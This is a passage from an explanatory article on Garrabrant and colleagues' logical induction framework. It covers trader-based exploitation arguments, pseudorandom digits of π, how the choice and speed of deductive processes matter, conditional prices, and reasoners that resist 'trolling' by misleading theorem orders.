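2. *Its possible losses are limited.* Suppose it has bought S shares in total. At most one share's worth is still open, and the rest are worth $1 each. In every plausible world, its shares are therefore worth at least S − 1 dollars.
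3. *Its profit is unlimited.* It paid at most 1 − ε/2 per share, so its net worth is at least (ε/2)S − 1 dollars. This is never below −$1, and it grows without limit as S grows.

No polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor, so it can't underprice these sentences infinitely often. This argument shows that the prices must become accurate but doesn't explain how. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs "is not very transparent".

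### The "maybe open" test

This trader has to work out which of its sentences the list has settled, but this may take longer than its polynomial time limit allows.

Garrabrant and colleagues get round this with a test they call "maybe open". A slow program, Open(φ, m), computes D_m and checks by truth table whether it proves or refutes φ. On day n, the trader runs this program for every m from 1 to n, but stops each run after n steps. If any run finishes in time and shows that D_m settles φ, the trader treats φ as settled. Otherwise, φ is "maybe open". The test takes about n² steps, so it runs in polynomial time.

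Suppose φ enters the list on day 100, and the slow program needs 5,000 steps to confirm it. If no other run gives an answer sooner, the trader learns on day 5,000 that φ is settled. Until then, it wrongly counts φ as open and buys less than it could. This slows the trader down, but exploitation has no deadline. The test never counts an open sentence as settled, which would be dangerous because the trader could then hold too many open shares at once. The test also eventually reports every sentence that the list settles, since each run of the slow program finishes in finitely many steps.

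A deductive process has to be computable partly so that a trader that can't keep up with its list of proved sentences can still simulate it and learn old results.

### Digits that nobody can predict

Provability Induction requires a quick way to write out sentences that are all true, or all false. In the sequence of claims "the 10th digit of π is a 7", "the 100th digit of π is a 7", "the 1,000th digit of π is a 7" and so on, presumably some are true and some are false, and there is no obvious way to tell which without calculating the digits.

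Predicting digits of π is hard only if their positions grow quickly. A program can calculate the first n digits of π in time polynomial in n, so a trader can work out the nth digit by day n. The price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n therefore ends up close to $0 or $1. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which soon become far too large for a trader to calculate the digits in time.

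For such cases, Theorem 4.4.2 uses a notion of *pseudorandomness* that depends on the market. It is defined using polynomial-time rules that give each sentence a weight between 0 and 1. The weights may vary continuously with the prices so far, and their sum must be infinite. A sequence of sentences, each of which Γ can prove or refute, is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences approaches p under every such rule. So no quick method can select sentences that are true more or less often than the rest. For any such sequence, the theorem guarantees that P_n(φ_n) approaches p.

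If the distant digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, the claim that one of them is a 7 will cost about 10 cents until the list settles it. The trader that enforces this works like the one for Provability Induction. If the claims cost 6 cents each, ten shares cost 60 cents and pay $1 on average. The trader loses most of the individual bets but profits on average, although Yuan describes it as making money each time. The trader also has to limit its open shares and wait for the list to settle them.

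The same theorem applies if Ramanujan is less reliable. If one in ten of his claims were false, and no quick rule could pick out the false ones, the price of a new claim would approach 90 cents.

The condition about π is an assumption. When Yuan wrote in 2016, nobody had proved that π is normal in base 10, which would imply that each digit makes up a tenth of the expansion in the long run. Even a proof of normality wouldn't establish the condition, because normality doesn't constrain the digits at a sparse set of positions such as the Ackermann numbers.

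### How long the market can take

All these results describe what happens eventually, so they don't limit how long a market can misprice a sequence first. Theorem 4.6.1 shows that a logical inductor remains one even if you change its prices on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every price on day 23 to zero.

If a theory can represent computable functions, as PA can, no program can calculate for every theorem a day by which its price will be high (Proposition 5.5.1). Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and margin ε and calculate a day after which φ, if it is a theorem, always has a price above 1 − ε. You could then determine whether φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin ε and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search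 succeeds. If φ isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds. This would decide which sentences are theorems of PA, and no program can do that.

### Sentences that the list never settles

That argument relies on Theorem 4.6.2, under which P_∞(φ) is less than 1 unless Γ proves φ, and greater than 0 unless Γ refutes it. The proof uses a trader that starts with $1. It buys one share when φ costs less than 50 cents, another when φ costs less than 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price approached zero, the trader's number of shares would grow without limit. If Γ doesn't refute φ, there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market without ever receiving a payout. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the price of a sentence that Γ doesn't prove from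 approaching $1.

The sentence "PA is consistent" means that no proof from the axioms of PA, however long, ends in a contradiction. If what PA proves about numbers is true, PA can neither prove nor refute this sentence. Its price in a logical inductor over PA therefore approaches a limit strictly between $0 and $1.

The market becomes much more confident about proofs of limited length. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and consider the claim that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols. Theorem 4.9.2 says that the price of this claim on day n approaches $1. For example, f(n) could be 10^(10^n). Each claim is true, and PA can prove it by checking a finite number of possible proofs. Each claim is also quick to write down, because it can include the program for f instead of the number f(n). The theorem then follows from Provability Induction, which says that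 prices approach $1 for any sequence of provable claims that can be written down quickly.

A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would do just as well on these claims, but it would be wrong about inconsistent theories until then. Theorem 4.9.4 shows that if a program can quickly write out a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

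The market can price the claim about each length near $1 and still price the general claim lower. This is possible because the list eventually rules out a proof of a contradiction of each ordinary length, but never rules out worlds in which a proof of a contradiction exists and has none of these lengths. Logicians describe such worlds using "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. Likewise, for prg, the price of each case ends up near $1, but the limiting price of the general rule stays below $1.

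Gaifman proposed in 1964 that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as a reasoner sees more and more of its instances hold. A logical inductor doesn't meet this standard. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, no computable method can both meet it and have coherent probabilities in the limit.

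## What depends on the choice of process

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor for every deductive process, but they prove their results about accurate prices only for processes that are complete for a consistent theory. The definition also allows processes that contradict themselves, and it does not specify how quickly or in what order theorems appear.

### Lists with mistakes in them

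Suppose φ is on the list and "not φ" joins it on day 50. No propositionally consistent world makes both true, so from day 50 there are no plausible worlds. Under Definition 3.5.1, exploitation depends on what a trader's holdings are worth in plausible worlds, so only the first 49 days count. A trader can buy only finitely many shares in that time, which limits its gains, so no trader exploits the market. Every market then meets the logical induction criterion, even one that prices "1+1=2" at zero forever.

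The same happens, less obviously, with any inconsistent theory. If the whole list rules out every world, some finite part of it already does, so from some day on no plausible worlds remain.

A deductive process can't remove a sentence, so it is awkward to picture it as a database of mathematicians' proofs. Mathematicians can withdraw a result when they find an error. If a deductive process included a false theorem and later its refutation, every market would trivially satisfy the logical induction criterion.

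A false sentence that never leads to a contradiction has a different effect, because the market ends up pricing it at nearly $1. For example, if PA is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA remains consistent when "PA is inconsistent" is added as an axiom. A logical inductor over this enlarged theory ends up assigning a price of nearly $1 both to "PA is inconsistent" and to each claim that no proof of up to a given length derives a contradiction from PA.

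### Adding an axiom

Sometimes a reasoner wants to know what would follow from a new axiom ψ. In probability theory, the probability of φ given ψ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by that of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues apply the same formula to market prices and cap the result at 1. The cap is needed because prices may not yet reflect the meaning of "and", so "φ and ψ" can have a higher price than ψ. If "φ and ψ" were priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, the formula without the cap would give 12.

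By Theorem 4.7.2, these conditional prices form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added. The main idea is that a trader can use ordinary trades to make a bet on φ that is cancelled if ψ is false. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 30, so the price of φ given ψ is 60 cents. A trader can buy one share of "φ and ψ" and sell 0.6 shares of ψ, at no net cost. If ψ is true, the trader gains 40 cents when φ is true and loses 60 when it is false, as if it had bought φ for 60 cents. If ψ is false, it breaks even. Traders can therefore copy a strategy against the conditional prices by trading at the ordinary ones.

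The theorem also covers an infinite sequence of new axioms, if a program can list them in polynomial time. On day n, the market is conditioned on the first n axioms. Conditioning on the axioms of PA therefore turns a logical inductor over an empty theory into one over PA.

If ψ contradicts Γ, the theorem still holds, but only because every market satisfies the criterion when the list is inconsistent. This leaves open how a reasoner should think about mathematical impossibilities. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, the mathematician would have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, any statement can be derived from its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a market's conditional prices to be reasonable long before ψ is disproved, but no theorem guarantees this.

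### How fast the list grows

Two lists can be complete for the same theory and still require different prices. The following example applies Definition 3.5.1 and isn't a published theorem.

Let φ_k be the false equation "0=1+1+…+1" with k + 1 ones, which is 2k + 3 characters long. Suppose a market correctly prices all these equations at zero, and uses the standard deductive process for PA, which on day n lists every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A proof includes the sentence it proves, so no sentence listed by day 100 is longer than 100 characters. The equation φ_50 has 103 characters, so no sentence listed by then contains it or any later equation.

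A trader takes one free share of φ_k on each day k. On day 100, there is a plausible world in which all the equations from φ_50 to φ_100 are true, and the trader's 51 shares in them are worth $51. In general, its best plausible net worth on day n is at least n/2 dollars. It can't lose money because it paid nothing for the shares. The trader therefore exploits the market, even though the market's prices were right and every share turns out to be worthless.

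Slightly higher prices may not prevent exploitation. If φ_k cost 1/k² dollars on day k, the trader would spend less than $1.65 in total, and its plausible gains would still have no limit. In a logical inductor over this list, the price of φ_k on day k must approach zero, by Provability Induction, but it must fall slowly enough that the sum of these prices is infinite.

A faster list could add "not φ_k" on day k and still be computable, nested and complete for PA. The free shares would then be worthless from the day the trader gets them, so its strategy would no longer work. But another trader could sell one share of φ_k on each day k without any risk, and its profit would be the sum of the prices. This sum must be finite, or the trader would exploit the market.

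Therefore, no market is a logical inductor over both lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor "over Γ" if it is one over some Γ-complete process, so the term does not distinguish between the two lists. The choice of list affects only how quickly prices must become accurate. With either list, the price of φ_k on day k approaches zero and the limiting prices are coherent.

Speed also depends on what counts as a day. *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors Over Other Complexity Classes* considers only days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, the nth being day 2^(2^n). If a market is a logical inductor, even exponential-time traders cannot exploit its prices on these days, judged by the deductive process's list on the same days. These day numbers grow so quickly that a computation exponential in n is polynomial in the original day number. If an exponential-time trader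 could exploit the prices on the selected days, a polynomial-time trader could therefore exploit the original market by making the same trades on those days and none on the others.

### Gains that nobody keeps

The trader in false equations counts as an exploiter because of gains it never keeps. Because the definition counts such gains, a market that used the limiting prices P_∞ every day would fail the criterion, even though those prices are coherent and the market's prices converge to them.

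To see why, suppose the axioms don't constrain the truth of the statements b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on. The first three can be true or false in eight combinations, whose limiting prices add up to $1, so at least one costs 12.5 cents or less. Similarly, at least one of the 2^m combinations of the first m statements costs 2^(−m) dollars or less.

A trader works through all the combinations for m = 1, then m = 2 and so on. Each day it sells what it holds and spends up to $1 on the next combination, buying at most 2^m shares. The prices never change, so it gets its money back when it sells. It never risks more than $1, but whenever it reaches a combination that costs 2^(−m) dollars or less, it holds 2^m shares that might each be worth $1, so its plausible gains have no limit.

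Some researchers have therefore proposed a weaker criterion, under which a trader exploits the market only if it actually makes the money. Constant prices would still fail if the criterion only required gains to last. A trader could spend 50 cents on one combination, 25 cents on a longer one that extends it, 12.5 cents on a still longer one, and so on, choosing combinations cheap enough to buy at least one share each time. If all of them were true, the trader would make unlimited gains for at most $1 and keep them. But they can all be true only in a set of worlds with probability zero, and one suggestion is to ignore gains in such sets.

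### Markets built for one list

A market could more easily pass a weaker criterion just because someone had built the right answers into it. For example, if a simple program generates the list, a market could contain that program and never learn anything.

One proposed remedy is to apply the criterion to methods instead of markets. A method takes the list so far and produces the day's prices, and these prices must satisfy the criterion for every deductive process. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues already meets this requirement. No fixed series of prices can meet it, because no market is a logical inductor over both of the PA lists above.

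According to an informal account, any method that meets the weaker criterion on every process also meets the original criterion on every process. The proof, reportedly mostly by the researcher Sam Eisenstat, is unpublished. The account was given from memory, and the result may need further technical assumptions.

The false equations suggest that some such assumption is needed. Suppose the weaker criterion counts only gains in worlds that the complete list leaves open. A method could then check whether the list so far matches the slower PA list. As long as it matches, the method uses the prices of a logical inductor over the faster PA list. If it ever stops matching, the method switches to the standard algorithm.

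Any departure comes after finitely many days, and changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. If there is no departure, the method fails the original criterion, because no market meets that criterion on both lists, but it passes the weaker one. Worlds plausible under the faster list are also plausible under the slower one, so a trader with limited losses under the slower list also has limited losses under the faster one. If that trader also made unlimited gains in worlds consistent with PA, it would exploit a logical inductor over the faster list, which is impossible. Under this reading, the method therefore meets the weaker criterion on every list but fails the original one on some.

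### Misleading orders

A malicious source could present true theorems in an order designed to mislead. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that this works against a reasoner that starts with computable probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule on each theorem it is shown. The result requires the reasoner to respect the logical connectives and give no theorem probability zero.

Let x be a sentence the reasoner is unsure about. Some theorem t of PA must have probability at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise, a program could use the reasoner's probabilities to separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes, which no program can do. The malicious source, or "troll", announces "if x, then t", which is a theorem because t is.

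Suppose x has probability 50%, and t has probability 50% given x. The announcement rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which had 25% of the probability, and none of the cases where x is false. The probability of x falls to 25/75, or a third, so its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2. After ten such announcements, the probability is below 0.1%. The troll can raise it again by doing the same to "not x", and can keep moving it up and down forever if x is never settled. The article credits the proof of this version mainly to Garrabrant. A follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, sketches an argument that even a troll with less computing power can succeed.

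A similar effect occurs in ordinary mathematics. The Banach–Tarski theorem, whose proof uses the axiom of choice, states that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns of this result might reasonably come to doubt the axiom.

A troll can't keep a logical inductor's prices swinging forever, because every price converges whatever order the theorems come in (Theorem 4.1.1). This holds even if the troll looks at the day's prices before choosing a theorem, as long as the troll is a program, because the resulting list is still computable. The standard algorithm limits how much a trader can gain from a price's swings, and that limit doesn't depend on the list. The number of swings is therefore limited too, although the number allowed may be enormous.

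*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a Bayesian reasoner, found by Eisenstat, that also resists trolls. The reasoner starts with a distribution μ that gives every sentence a nonzero probability. It assumes that nature draws sentences from μ one at a time, skips any that a truth table shows to contradict the earlier ones, and announces the rest in the order drawn. When the reasoner observes a theorem, it updates on the fact that this sentence came next, not merely on its truth. It therefore takes into account how the evidence was selected, which affects what one should conclude from it.

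Until x is settled, nature might always announce it next, so its probability can't fall below μ(x). Nature might also announce not x, so the probability of x can't rise above 1 − μ(not x). If μ(x) and μ(not x) are both 1%, a troll can only move the probability of x between 1% and 99%. The probabilities also converge, and their limits depend only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. Theorem 4.1.1 doesn't guarantee this for logical inductors, which might reach different limits for an undecidable sentence if the same theorems came in a different order.

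The protection is weak for most sentences. As a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out, the chances in μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a chance above 1%. The bounds let the probabilities of almost all the other sentences swing across nearly the whole range. The results about Eisenstat's reasoner also concern only bounds and limits, and don't include anything like Provability Induction.

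### Observations and coin tosses

A deductive process has to be computable, but there may be no program that can predict what a camera will see. This is a problem for Garrabrant and colleagues' suggestion that the list could describe a webcam image. Coin tosses raise the same problem. They say that one can build a logical inductor with access to randomness by adding one random bit a day, but they don't develop the idea.

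Much of the construction would still work. On day n, the algorithm needs only the list up to that day, so someone could feed in observations as they arrived. The trader that forces prices to converge uses only prices, so it wouldn't be affected. But the patient trader behind Provability Induction runs the list's program to check which of its shares have been settled. It can't run a camera that way, so it would need some other way to get what the camera had recorded.

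Alternatively, one can keep the list purely mathematical and express observations as statements that the axioms don't mention, such as b_1 for "the first bit is 1". By Theorem 4.6.5, the limiting price of any finite string of such bits is more than a fixed fraction of its probability under Solomonoff's universal predictor, which combines the predictions of all programs and favours short ones. The market therefore assigns reasonable probabilities to observations, at least in the limit, even if the list contains only theorems of arithmetic. *Universal Inductors* extends this approach by informally restating the theory in terms of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits.

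### Choosing what to prove next

In all these cases, the list comes from outside, and the market can't request a particular proof. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture might want the algorithm to concentrate on sentences that would help settle it, but it has no way to do this. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as an open problem and speculate that a separate program could decide how to spend its computing time by using a partly trained logical inductor to identify facts that are likely to be related.

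*All Mathematicians are Trollable* raises a related worry, that reasoners who choose their own proofs might mislead themselves by choosing badly. A logical inductor's prices would still converge, but a bad choice could delay the proof of any given theorem for an arbitrarily long time.

The original framework is still in use, for example in the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026), which presents logical induction with a slow deductive process. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related theory centred on decisions. It describes an agent that chooses among options without being able to work out all their consequences. The agent's hypotheses predict rewards for particular choices. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predicted rewards are received. Rewards therefore play the role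 that proved theorems play in logical induction.
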